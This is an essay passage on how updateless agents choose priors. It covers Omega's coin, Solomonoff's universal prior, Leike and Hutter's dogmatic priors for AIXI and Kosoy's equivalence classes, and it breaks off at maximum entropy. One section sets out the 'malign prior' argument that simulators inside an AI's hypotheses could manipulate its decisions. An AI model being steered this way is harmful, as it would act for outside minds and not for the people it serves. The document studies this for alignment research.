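If weights on worlds measure how much an agent cares about them, it isn't obvious why anyone should care about worlds where things go badly. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* proposed a "wishful thinking" prior, which puts all its weight on worlds where everything happens to work out as he wants. There are infinitely many such worlds, and also infinitely many where your success depends on how much of your skin is covered in red body paint. Science favours simple worlds, but the commenter had no strong preference for simplicity, and he may well die in those worlds.

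A defender of the caring view replied that people don't care only about the worlds that suit them, and that they have no more reason to adopt such a prior than to change their utility function so that everything has infinite utility. He asked the commenter to imagine a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If the commenter still wouldn't put all his money into lottery tickets, he argued, then he already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter conceded that this was a good point but still wondered what he would actually experience, adding that he had tried wishing for things when he was younger and it hadn't worked.

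The caring view can accommodate that experience. Suppose an agent cares most about worlds with simple laws and has seen wishing fail many times. Among the worlds that fit what it has seen, those where wishing keeps failing are simpler than those where it suddenly starts to work. The agent therefore gives more weight to how its choices turn out in the worlds where wishing keeps failing, so it behaves just like an agent that has learned from experience. The same answer applies to another commenter's worry that, on this view, it would mean nothing that coins have landed heads about half the time.

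So the view doesn't justify wishful thinking, at least for people who care about roughly what most of us do. But if someone really does care only about the body-paint worlds, the only criticism the view allows is a moral one. The defender accepted this, and said that choosing the initial weights would become a question for moral philosophy, as choosing the right utility function already is.

### Moving weight between the prior and the utilities

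The caring view is hard to rule out because an agent's choices depend only on the product P(w) · U(w, π). If we increase the probability of a world and reduce all the utilities there by the same factor, every policy keeps its value.

Two agents face Omega. Agent A has the usual prior and values every dollar equally. Agent B thinks heads is very unlikely but values a dollar after heads a hundred times as much as a dollar after tails.

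| | Prior for heads and tails | Value of a dollar after heads and after tails | Value of paying Omega |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = 4,950 |
| Agent B | 1/101 and 100/101 | 50.5 and 0.505 | 1/101 × 505,000 − 100/101 × 50.5 = 4,950 |

For both agents, a dollar after heads and a dollar after tails each contribute 1/2 to the value of a policy, so they will make the same choice whatever sums Omega offers or asks for. An agent that had B's prior but valued dollars equally after heads and tails would be indifferent about paying, because 1/101 is the probability at which paying breaks even.

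In general, take any prior P′ that gives positive weight to the same worlds as P, and let

U′(w, π) = U(w, π) · P(w) / P′(w).

Then P′ and U′ rank every policy exactly as P and U do. Only a probability of zero is fixed, because zero times any utility is still zero.

The same algebra works for agents that update, so UDT did not create this problem. But an updating agent's probabilities are also its beliefs about what happened, whereas an updateless agent ranks policies using weights that are separate from its beliefs about the coin. A commenter on Dai's post raised a similar case, an altruist who still cares about the heads worlds after learning that he isn't in one. How much he cares about them is separate from his near certainty that the coin landed tails in his own world.

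UDT needs that separate quantity, and "how much the agent cares about what happens after heads" describes it well. Someone who believes in degrees of reality could answer that it is the agent's opinion about how real the heads branch is. No choice the agent makes could show which description is right.

### What would fix the prior?

Decision theorists have long known a version of this problem. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* describes the orthodox view, which Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey endorsed, as taking preferences between acts to be fundamental. A representation theorem shows that if the preferences obey certain axioms, some probability function and utility function together represent them. In Savage's framework the probabilities are unique only if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. If utility may depend on the state, as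 B's does, many probability functions fit the same preferences.

The assumption looks harmless for Omega's coin because few people can think of a reason to value a dollar more if the coin landed heads. So we describe someone who pays as A rather than B. But the assumption is a judgment about value, which is harder to make when the worlds differ in more than a coin toss.

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, apparently written in 2026, David Matolcsi would like to define your probability for an event as the odds at which you are indifferent between betting on it and betting against it. He tried to find a suitable prize for these bets. Money doesn't work. Suppose you would rather have one dollar if there is no hyperinflation in the next ten years than ten dollars if there is. This doesn't show that you think hyperinflation unlikely, because ten dollars won't buy much if it happens.

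Pleasant experiences such as eating chocolate avoid that difficulty but have another. Matolcsi illustrates it with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. Each time she wakes, she can choose between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number between 0 and 1 is below p. Her probability for heads is supposed to be the p at which she is indifferent between the two.

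If two identical chocolates, both forgotten, are worth exactly twice as much as one, she is indifferent when

1/2 = 1/2 · p + 1/2 · 2p,

so p = 1/3. But she may think that having the same experience again adds nothing. Then only the chance of getting at least one chocolate matters, and she is indifferent when

1/2 = 1/2 · p + 1/2 · (1 − (1 − p)²),

which gives p ≈ 0.382. Her "probability" has changed because of what she thinks about the value of repeated experiences, although she has learned nothing about the coin.

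Matolcsi's best candidate is a new happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth can affect it. This works well for questions about rain and hyperinflation. It fails for more exotic questions, such as whether we live in a simulation, because we'd have to say whether the planet appears inside the simulation or outside it. For questions about the number of alien civilisations, one more planet may be worth less in a universe that is already full of life.

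A broad prior has to assign probabilities to the possible answers to these questions. We can infer an agent's prior from its choices only if we know of something it values equally in every world, and we can't learn that from the choices alone. Matolcsi uses probabilities for mundane questions, where he assumes a materialistic world outside any simulation. For exotic questions, he refuses to give a probability and asks instead what bet or action is in question. That is a reasonable way to avoid confusion, but an updateless agent choosing a policy for all these worlds would still have to weigh them against each other.

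### Beliefs, values and whether an agent needs both

Earlier in 2009, in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai had asked the more basic question of why preferences should divide into beliefs and values at all. He reported Nesov's observation, which goes further than rescaling, that one can represent preferences by two probability functions and mix the functions without changing the preferences.

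For example, suppose rain and sun each have a probability of 0.5, with utilities of 0.4 and 1.6. Multiplying each probability by its utility gives 0.2 and 0.8, which add up to 1 and so form a second probability function. We can replace the original probabilities with the average of the two functions, 0.35 for rain and 0.65 for sun. Dividing 0.2 and 0.8 by these gives new utilities of about 0.57 and 1.23. Sun is still better than rain, and not knowing which you will get still has a value of 1, between the two. An agent with these preferences could assign sun a probability of 0.5 or 0.65, and no choice between the three prospects would reveal which.

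In the comments on the post, Nesov said the choice of representation wasn't very interesting, because it doesn't change behaviour. Dai replied that it matters once someone wants to correct one half and leave the other alone. His example was coherent extrapolated volition, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI work out what an ideal humanity would want, partly by correcting people's wrong beliefs while treating their values with much more respect.

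Correcting an agent's prior without adjusting its values can do harm. The two agents that pay Omega make the same choices, and both will pay the $100 as long as the reward after heads is more than $100. Suppose an adviser decides that B is wrong about the coin, changes its prior to one half, and leaves its values alone. B now pays if 1/2 × 50.5 × R is greater than 1/2 × 0.505 × 100, where R is the reward, so it will hand over $100 for any reward above $1. If B's unusual prior and values were only another way of representing A's preferences, then B had made no error about the coin, and the adviser's change did harm.

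An updateless agent may not need a prior at all. The formula Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π) assumes Independence, which means that what you prefer to happen in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Dai describes three boxes. Two are transparent and free, one containing an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and contains an apple or an orange depending on a coin toss. An expected-utility maximiser can't value the third box more than the better of the two fruits, so it has no reason to pay the penny.

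Dai's original version of UDT allowed preferences over combinations of what happens in different worlds. An agent might most prefer an apple in one world and an orange in the other, and it would then buy the third box. Such an agent ranks policies but has no prior. According to Dai, it can't be said to have a belief about which of the two worlds is real.

A common argument for calling this agent irrational is that people who violate Independence will pay to trade one thing for another until they are back where they started with less money. Dai thought this confused two different faults, because preferences can violate Independence without being circular. The argument seems especially weak against an updateless agent, because it picks one policy at the outset and never trades it for another.

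Dai suggested two practical reasons for keeping beliefs apart from values. First, an agent that represents its preferences as probabilities and utilities has to update only the probabilities. Second, people who share a prior can tell each other their conclusions without passing on all the evidence. The first reason doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't update, and the second applies only if the agent has others to communicate with.

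Another reason to use a prior is that it stores preferences compactly. With ten worlds and ten possible outcomes in each, an agent that scores worlds separately needs 100 numbers, while an agent with arbitrary preferences over combinations has to rank ten billion of them. This is a good reason, but it makes the prior a storage tool, so correctness would apply to the ranking of policies rather than to the prior itself.

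### Objective, subjective or a bit of both

Many people feel that this account must be incomplete, because some priors seem wrong. Matolcsi says that if someone gave a 50 per cent probability to Bigfoot standing in the next room, he wouldn't treat it as a matter of taste, like a preference for vanilla ice cream.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, tried to explain this feeling without making probability a feature of the world outside our heads. He compared probability with addition. A cosmic ray might make a calculator display 6 when it adds 2 + 3, but the sum is still 5. Similarly, a brain works out the probability that a lottery ticket will win, but the calculation is about the lottery balls, not the brain, so you can't improve your chances by thinking differently.

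Yudkowsky imagined someone born with a prior that gives his lottery ticket a 90 per cent chance of winning, when you think the chance is one in a hundred million. He is as coherent as you are, and no more inclined to change his prior than you are to change yours. Yudkowsky concluded that you should still think he is wrong. You can only judge his prior with your own mind, but that doesn't make the two priors equally good.

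Yudkowsky had started from the view of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought that probabilities exist in the mind but that there is only one correct prior for a given state of partial information. Jaynes recommended always including that information in the notation, as P(A | I) and never just P(A). Yudkowsky endorsed this advice and concluded from it that one can't get rid of I by going back far enough, because every probability is in some mind. He thought Jaynes would have approved of this conclusion.

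Demski accepts an imaginary opponent's charge that he is a realist about probabilities, but only in the sense in which Yudkowsky was a realist about morality. Demski thinks we are still working out which prior we endorse, just as we are still working out what we value. On this view, an agent's prior could be wrong by the agent's own standards, which a plain subjectivist would not allow.

This makes sense of the question "which prior should I use?" when an agent asks it about itself, but it doesn't give us a prior that is correct for everyone. The two updateless agents with priors of 50 per cent and 0.5 per cent for heads could both reflect indefinitely and still endorse the priors they started with. Each would regard its own prior as objectively right. Yudkowsky says that some priors are better than ours because they give more probability to what actually happens, though we can't tell in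 advance which ones. But for Omega's coin, that test favours a prior that would lead the agent to refuse to pay.

Epistemologists have a related debate about whether a body of evidence ever permits more than one rational credence. Roger White argues that it doesn't. If your evidence permitted you either to believe something or to disbelieve it, he says, you might as well take a pill that gives you one of the two opinions at random. Miriam Schoenfield, who defends the permissive view, replies that people can rationally have different standards for weighing evidence, and that if you think yours tend to lead you to the truth, you have a reason to follow them instead of taking the pill. Matthew Kopec and Michael Titelbaum also defend the permissive view, arguing that evidence supports a conclusion only relative to a method of reasoning and that more than one method can be rational.

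White's view would yield a correct prior only if it held even for someone with no evidence. It isn't enough that ordinary evidence permits a single credence, because after the toss the agent that pays Omega and the agent that refuses have the same evidence, and both are certain of tails.

Schoenfield's reply is less comforting for updateless agents than for people. People with different standards can usually hope that more evidence will lead them to agree or show that one of them is less reliable, but the two agents can't. The first expects that a pill giving it the other's prior would cost it $4,950, and the second expects that the opposite pill would cost it $49.50. Permissivism would allow both priors, but it differs from the caring view because permissivists generally think of credences as attempts to get at the truth.

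Kosoy is content with a subjective prior. In the discussion under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, she said she expected rationality to fix the prior only up to a constant factor. She suggested that agents with a given prior are likely to flourish in universes drawn from that prior, and asked Dai what he still found unsatisfying.

Dai's post lists seven open problems, including how to treat values that depend on who or where one is and how to define logical counterfactuals. The choice of prior is not listed separately and comes up only in his replies, though he warned that the list might be incomplete. The closest listed problem is anthropic reasoning, or reasoning about one's own place among observers, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. UDT treats rival approaches to anthropic reasoning as different preferences, and Dai asks whether this is right and where the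 preferences are supposed to come from.

When a commenter asked what was wrong with that treatment, Dai said he knew of no good reason to think it wrong. But he didn't think calling something a preference solves the problem unless we can also show that there are no right preferences, or show what the right ones are. He added that we don't have a great record of solving ethical problems. Both remarks also apply to the caring interpretation of the prior, which he had favoured in 2009. Replying to Demski in 2024, he said he wasn't sure the prior is subjective. He also said that working out the nature of our priors and what they should contain is part of the overall project of philosophy.

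## Priors that favour simple worlds

Dai objected that any fully specified prior contains information nobody can account for. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, comes closest to answering him. It gives some weight to every world a computer program could generate, and more to those that short programs generate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, contrasts it with the usual Bayesian view that a prior expresses assumptions which suit only some circumstances and which nobody can justify absolutely. Advocates of Solomonoff's prior think it suits every case, and they cite theorems about prediction as evidence. But an updateless agent also needs its prior to weigh branches that it knows did not happen.

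### How the prior works

Choose a universal Turing machine U, and suppose that its programs and its output consist of 0s and 1s. The universal prior gives a string of data x the weight

P_U(x) = Σ_s 2^(−ℓ(s)),

where the sum runs over the programs s whose output begins with x, and ℓ(s) is the length of s in bits. If a program already prints x, the sum leaves out longer programs that merely add further bits to it.

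P_U(x) is also the probability that U prints x if we choose its program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. We would get any particular three-bit program one time in eight. A million 1s in a row have a fairly large weight, because a short loop prints them. A typical record of a million coin tosses has a weight of roughly 2^(−1,000,000), because no program much shorter than the record prints it.

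Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the weights of the possible continuations can add up to less than the weight of x. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers agents whose utility functions cover histories that end as well as those that continue forever. One can interpret the missing weight as the chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance about what comes next. An updateless agent would have to choose between these interpretations before ranking its policies, because the missing weight may contribute to their value.

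In these formulas x is usually a stream of observations, whereas UDT needs weights for whole worlds. Dai's original version already treats worlds as programs, so the natural choice is P(w) = 2^(−ℓ(w)). This avoids a difficulty that Matolcsi raises in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. A program that prints one person's observations must contain both the laws of nature and a pointer to that person's place in the universe, so a prior over observations favours observers who are easy to locate. A prior over whole worlds needs no pointer. It also meets the mugging's requirement of ignorance about Omega's coin, because its definition does not depend on how the coin landed.

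### What the theorems prove

Suppose M is a rival method of prediction that a computer can carry out, and let K(M) be the length of the shortest instruction that makes U imitate M. Any input to M becomes a program for U if we put this instruction in front of it, so

P_U(x) ≥ 2^(−K(M)) · P_M(x)

for every x. This property is called dominance, and Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, uses it to derive a bound on prediction error. Score a forecaster by the negative logarithm, to base 2, of the probability it gave to what happened. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. The total loss on a sequence x is then −log₂ P(x), and taking logarithms of the inequality gives

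total loss of the universal prior ≤ total loss of M + K(M).

If M takes 100 bits to describe, the universal prior's total log loss never exceeds M's by more than 100 bits, however long the sequence is. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach argued that we can't prove induction will succeed, but may be able to prove that it succeeds if any method does.

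The invariance theorem compares two universal machines, U and V. Suppose U can run V's programs with the help of an interpreter c bits long, and V can run U's programs with an interpreter d bits long. Then, for every x,

2^(−c) · P_V(x) ≤ P_U(x) ≤ 2^d · P_V(x).

The two priors differ by at most a constant factor. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) looks at how different authors choose a machine, and reports the usual view among computer scientists that the choice seldom matters because most results in the field hold only up to a constant.

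### What is left without updating

Dominance and invariance are inequalities between priors, so they hold whether or not anyone updates. The error bound also holds, but it is about the forecasts of someone who conditions on each observation. It gives a learner a reason to use the universal prior, because a poor choice of machine adds only a limited number of bits to the learner's loss. An updateless agent, however, still ranks policies by the original weights after making observations.

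Suppose c and d are both 10, so each world's weight can shift by a factor of up to 2^10 in either direction. The ratio between two worlds' weights can then shift by a factor of up to 2^20, or about a million. The table shows how this can affect the case where Omega requests $100 against a reward of $10,000.

| Machine | Weight of heads world | Weight of tails world | Value of paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
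| U | 2^(−50) | 2^(−50) | 2^(−50) × (10,000 − 100), which is positive |
| V | 2^(−60) | 2^(−40) | 2^(−60) × (10,000 − 100 × 2^20), which is negative |

An agent using U pays and an agent using V refuses, even though both have universal priors. A learner with V's weights would return to even odds after twenty observations that each doubled the odds of the heads world, but an updateless agent with those weights would keep refusing.

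Ten bits is slightly more than a typed character normally takes up (eight bits), but a shift of seven bits in the ratio is enough to reverse a trade with stakes of 100 to 1.

The theorem allows these shifts but doesn't imply that ordinary programming languages produce them. The heads and tails worlds in Omega's story share nearly all of their program and may differ in a single random bit. Most languages would lengthen or shorten both descriptions equally, so the ratio would stay the same, which is a good reason to expect universal priors to agree about ordinary coins.

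This reason is weaker for No-mega, who rewards people who would have refused Omega, because No-mega's world needs different code. If Omega's description is two bits shorter in some language, No-mega has a quarter of Omega's weight. If you will meet one or the other, paying is then worth $3,960 and refusing $2,000. In a language where the descriptions are equally long, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000. A two-bit difference is enough to change the decision, and nobody knows which language gives the correct description lengths.

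### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much a bad choice of machine can harm even an agent that updates. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior over computable environments, updates on what it observes, and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward, where the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. It learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but may never find out what other actions would have led to.

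Their "dogmatic prior" uses this gap. Take any computable policy π, any universal prior ξ over environments, and a small number ε. Let ν be an environment that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and gives it a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

which is still universal, because it gives every computable environment some weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations equally well, so no evidence distinguishes them. The agent's probability for ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 1/1000, it is about 99.9 per cent sure that deviating leads to hell. It therefore values any deviation at less than 0.001, and sticks to π for as long as it expects π to earn more than that.

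For example, let π be a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. It earns an average reward of 1/3, and a dogmatic AIXI will follow it even though random guessing would earn 1/2. This prior doesn't need a very exotic machine, since when ε is 1/1000, the machine that generates it can run the original machine's programs with an interpreter of at most ten bits.

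Leike and Hutter's other construction, the "indifference prior", is for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Their machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key and uses it to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Every key is equally likely, so the agent expects the same rewards whatever it does, and every policy is optimal. This machine is less natural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer and an agent with a different lifetime needs a different machine.

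These results also undermine two ways of showing that AIXI is the best possible agent. Shane Legg and Hutter had defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. With a suitable choice of the machine that defines this prior, any computable policy scores close to the maximum, including one that does nothing. AIXI itself can score close to the minimum if its prior is defined by a different machine from the one used in the measure.

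The other argument uses Pareto optimality, which means that no alternative does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Raising one environment's weight improves prediction there but probably worsens it in others, and *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that the universal prior is Pareto optimal for prediction. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the task is to act, because for any policy and any rival, some computable environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail to converge on optimal behaviour.

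### Would forced exploration help?

In a LessWrong discussion of the result, *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, a commenter who was apparently Dai said one could construct similar examples for UDT. He concluded that it isn't good enough for a prior to be universal, and that we need to find out which prior is right.

Another participant disagreed that there is one correct prior and proposed a learning phase instead. The operator would override the agent's controls and make it try many actions, so it could learn that deviating from π does not lead to hell. Dai asked what would happen if the prior gave a large weight to a world just like ours, except that lots of good things happen if someone blows up the sun. No safe learning phase would test that hypothesis. He also imagined an experiment that would distinguish between two theories of physics that fit all the evidence so far, but would destroy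 the universe if one of them were true. Whether to run it depends on how likely that theory is. A fixed minimum rate of exploration can't replace a good prior, because the right amount of exploration depends on the prior.

Forced exploration helps an updateless agent even less. AIXI would escape from the dogmatic prior if someone forced it to deviate once and nothing terrible happened. But suppose an updateless agent's prior gives half its weight to worlds where a powerful being rewards it for following π in all the *other* worlds. Even if the agent explores this world thoroughly and becomes certain that no such being exists here, it will still follow π if the reward is large enough, because the being's worlds keep their weight, as strange hypotheses do in Demski's Lizard World.

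AIXI also treats itself as outside its environment, whereas the worlds in an updateless agent's prior contain the agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a version of AIXI with a universal prior over its actions and observations together. If every observation repeats the agent's last action and an adversary chooses the actions, this prior can fail to learn the rule, though a person would spot it immediately. Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem in deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the failure, and their paper doesn't cover UDT. But their result shows that technical details that look harmless in prediction can matter once an agent's actions are part of the data.

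### The search for a natural machine

All this would matter less if one machine, or a small family of similar machines, were clearly the right choice. Matolcsi explains why we need such a restriction. In a suitably contrived language, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing next door" is a very short program, so someone who thinks Bigfoot is probably next door could claim to be following a universal prior.

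Any prior over infinitely many programs must eventually give long ones very little weight, because at most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. Simplicity is unavoidable in this sense, but that doesn't help, because a prior can meet this condition and still prefer longer programs up to a length of a million bits. The condition also holds for every language, including the one with Bigfoot built in.

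Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine. He imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with moves more likely where the interpreter is short, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines, but none exists. Another option is to allow only machines with short interpreters to and from some reference machine, though someone then has to choose that machine.

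Averaging over all machines doesn't avoid the choice either. Young proves that such an average is itself a universal prior, and that every universal prior is such an average. The result depends on the weights we give the machines. If we give U and V from the table equal weight, the tails world gets 1,024 times the weight of the heads world, and the agent refuses to pay. If we add a third machine with V's two weights swapped, the two worlds get equal weight and the agent pays. Young's method can learn from data which machines predict well, but it does so by updating their weights.

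*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people could agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that is the obvious choice. If several machines are obvious choices, the agreed machine can contain an interpreter for each, and each program can begin with a short pointer to the interpreter it needs. This would help scientists compare results. But agreement doesn't make the weights right. For example, two people who agree on a machine that favours No-mega will both refuse Omega.

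Some participants in *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* expected that an ordinary language such as C++, with nothing strange added, would avoid the dogmatic prior, though they admitted that this was an instinct and not a proof. The instinct seems likely to be right about priors that someone has rigged on purpose, but it leaves open whether the priors from different ordinary languages would match to within a couple of bits on Omega and No-mega.

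### Nobody can compute it

The best-known objection to the universal prior is that no computer can calculate it. Sterkenburg traces the reason to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computable method p eventually learns every computable pattern. We can then write a program that runs p at each step and prints a symbol to which p assigns a probability of at most one half. The program's output is a computable pattern, but p does no better than chance on it and never learns it. So no computable method is universal, and the universal prior can learn every computable pattern only because it isn't computable itself. Sterkenburg thinks this spoils the comparison with Reichenbach, because if the possible methods of prediction are the computable ones, the universal prior isn't among them.

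Defenders of the Solomonoff prior reply that it is an ideal to approximate. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) classifies several versions of the prior by how far they are from being computable. We can approach P_U(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding 2^(−ℓ(s)) each time a new program s prints x. But we never know how much weight is still missing, so further computation may reverse a comparison between two strings.

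An updateless agent whose worlds are programs can easily work out their weights by counting bits. Determining what each program does under each policy is harder, and Dai left that to his "mathematical intuition subroutine". The objection then becomes a problem about logical uncertainty, where some people would apply a universal prior to theorems as well.

### Worlds that no program generates

The universal prior gives no weight to a world that no program could generate. Dai illustrated the problem with a thought experiment that Matolcsi retells. An advanced alien civilisation, which has otherwise proved trustworthy and benevolent, tells us that it has a halting oracle, a device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. Someone with the universal prior must therefore be certain that the aliens are wrong, whatever evidence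 they offer. Most people would think the claim unlikely but would not give it zero probability.

Dai (2009) argued in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* that no prior can be broad enough, even if a broader one could include such worlds. Any prior P gives some objects a probability smaller than 1 divided by 3↑↑↑3, a tiny number with a short name (the arrows are a notation for enormous numbers). We can describe one of these objects in a single sentence, as the first in some fixed ordering to which P gives a probability below this number. A prior that favours short descriptions should therefore give that object a much larger probability, but P doesn't, because we chose the object for its small probability.

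Demski asked whether the argument works only if description length is all that matters. Dai replied with a version based on dominance. For each n, let a new prior P′ give probability 1/3ⁿ to the first object whose probability under P is below 1/(3↑↑↑n). Because 1/3ⁿ shrinks far more slowly than 1/(3↑↑↑n), no constant factor is enough for P to dominate P′. Anyone who can define P can define P′ in a slightly richer language, so every prior we can define fails to dominate some other prior we can define.

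Yudkowsky answered that the universal prior is meant to predict the universe as well as any computable method can, even if the universe itself is not computable. He added that people who reason about halting oracles are presumably carrying out a computation. Dai proposed a contest in which a being with an uncomputable mind always chooses the symbol to which the universal prior assigns the lower probability. The rule "always guess 0" would then beat the universal prior by an unlimited number of correct guesses. Yudkowsky replied that predictions should be scored by logarithmic loss. The universal prior's probabilities would move towards 50 per cent, and by that measure it would lose by only a finite amount to a rule that treated the sequence as coin tosses. He asked for an example without a superintelligent adversary.

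Dai's next example used the busy beaver numbers, which grow faster than any computable function. A sequence consists of runs of 1s whose lengths are busy beaver numbers, with a single 0 after each run. In every round you can bet on 1 and take a sure payment of 2^(−100), or bet on 0 and receive 1 if the next symbol is 0. A person who understands the sequence soon stops betting on 0, because the runs become so long that the sure payments from one run add up to more than the 1 gained by predicting a 0. The universal prior gives a 0 a probability above 2^(−100) at any position with a short enough description, such as twice the length of the last run. An agent using it bets on 0 there, is wrong, and misses the sure payment. According to Dai, these losses add up without limit. To do better, the person only has to prove that one strategy beats another, which doesn't require computing the busy beaver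 numbers.

Yudkowsky's reply defends the universal prior well as a way of making predictions. Even if the aliens really had an oracle, some programs would always reproduce its answers so far, and an updating agent could keep switching to the ones that still fit. An updateless agent gives those programs their original weights, which shrink as the list of answers they must reproduce gets longer. It gives no weight to the world with a real oracle, so it will never sacrifice anything in other worlds for a benefit in that one, however large the benefit or strong the evidence.

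### Reasoners inside the hypotheses

The AI researcher Paul Christiano and others have argued that the universal prior may be "malign", meaning that intelligent beings within its hypotheses could manipulate the people who use it. Some short programs generate whole universes, and in some of these universes civilisations may arise that can simulate people in our position. The simulated people's observations match ours so far, so their universe is among the prior's hypotheses about what we will see next. The simulators can choose what the simulated people see next to influence the decisions of real people who rely on the prior.

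Matolcsi argues that these hypotheses could have most of the weight. We seem to live in the millennium in which our species either spreads to other planets or dies out, and only a tiny fraction of a universe's usable energy ever powers biological minds in such a period. A mature civilisation could control a large share of that energy. He thinks simulated minds like ours would far outnumber real ones even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that such a civilisation would spend a billionth of its resources on simulating them. Someone about to make an important decision would then have to ask what the simulators want her to believe.

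The argument depends on guesses about the motives and resources of civilisations in other possible universes, which nobody can check. Matolcsi says the problem affects every formal prior he can think of, not only Solomonoff's.

Simulators can manipulate an updateless agent without causing false predictions. The agent chooses one policy for all the worlds in its prior, so simulators can reward it in their world for what it would do in ours. Their influence depends on their world's prior weight multiplied by the size of the reward, and it would not shrink even if the agent had proof that it was outside any simulation.

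### Kosoy's equivalence class

In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy gave an exact form to her view that rationality fixes the prior only up to a constant factor: what can be right is an equivalence class of priors. Two priors μ and ν belong to the same class if, for some constant C greater than zero,

μ ≤ Cν and ν ≤ Cμ

everywhere. By the invariance theorem, all universal priors of Solomonoff's kind are in one class. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes a similar approach and counts as predictions of its theory only those that are the same for every universal machine.

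This works well for long-run predictions, but the class is too wide to settle whether the agent should pay Omega. The priors from machines U and V satisfy Kosoy's condition with C = 2^10, yet one agent pays and the other refuses. Even the two agents' priors of 50 per cent and 0.5 per cent for heads are equivalent, with C = 100. If there are only finitely many worlds, *all* priors that give each of them some weight are in the same class. To guarantee that two agents agree about a trade at 100 to 1 when one gives both branches equal weight, C would have to be below 10, or about 3.3 bits. Keeping only the conclusions that hold for every universal machine wouldn't help either, because the agent pays Omega under some machines and refuses under others.

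Kosoy's defence therefore depends on her claim that different *reasonable* measures of complexity will lead to similar results. One such measure, which she gives as an example, is the length of an expression in the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for writing programs. The claim is plausible for an ordinary coin, where both branches have nearly the same description. It is much less certain for Omega and No-mega, because the results would have to match within a bit or two, and nobody has shown that different sensible languages give such close results for such different worlds.

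Her claim was about AI alignment. She would have the machine start from a measure of complexity and then learn its user's prior. The error bound does apply here, since the machine is predicting the user's prior from evidence, and a poor starting language adds only a limited number of bits to the bound. The machine would then weigh Omega against No-mega as its user does. Dai had suggested something similar in *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*. Even if no prior is correct for everyone, he wrote, there might be a "right prior for me" that we could somehow extract and build into an AI. Neither proposal helps a user decide what weights to give Omega and No-mega if she hasn't yet made up her mind.

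## Priors meant to express ignorance

Someone who hasn't made up her mind about Omega and No-mega could try to base her prior on that indecision. Objective Bayesians have proposed several rules for turning a state of information, including ignorance, into a single set of probabilities. Jaynes (1968) argued in *Prior Probabilities* that decision theory needs such a rule because, once we have settled how the data arise, how bad each mistake would be and which data we have seen, only the prior is left to decide between the remaining reasonable choices. Statisticians can often reply that more data will make the prior matter less, but that reply isn't available to an updateless agent.

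### Equal weight for every case

Under the principle of indifference, you list the N possible cases and, if you know no reason to favour any of them, give each a probability of 1/N. For Omega's coin the natural list is heads and tails, so the agent gives each a probability of 1/2 and pays. The principle requires more than coherence. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), the standard axioms of probability can't express it.

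Dividing confidence equally among the possibilities can give different probabilities depending on how the possibilities are listed. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2021) describes his six-year-old godson following the 2020 American election. The boy knows that Joe, Donald and Jo are running, and almost nothing else. If he divides his confidence equally among the three, he gives Joe a 1/3 probability of winning. If he divides it equally between "Joe wins" and "Joe loses", he gives Joe 1/2, and he has no information that favours either list.

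Giving equal weight to every possibility on a list can also prevent learning. In *Varieties of Bayesianism*, Weisberg considers ten tosses of a coin you know nothing about. If you weight all 1,024 possible sequences equally, the probability of heads on the tenth toss is still 1/2 after nine heads in a row. Rudolf Carnap preferred to give equal weight to each possible *number* of heads, from zero to ten, and then divide that weight equally among the sequences with that number. After nine heads, the probability of a tenth is 10/11. Carnap's answer is more sensible, but we choose his list because we already think that a coin that has mostly landed heads will tend to keep landing heads.

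### Maximum entropy

Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy extends indifference to people who know something about the outcomes. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i.

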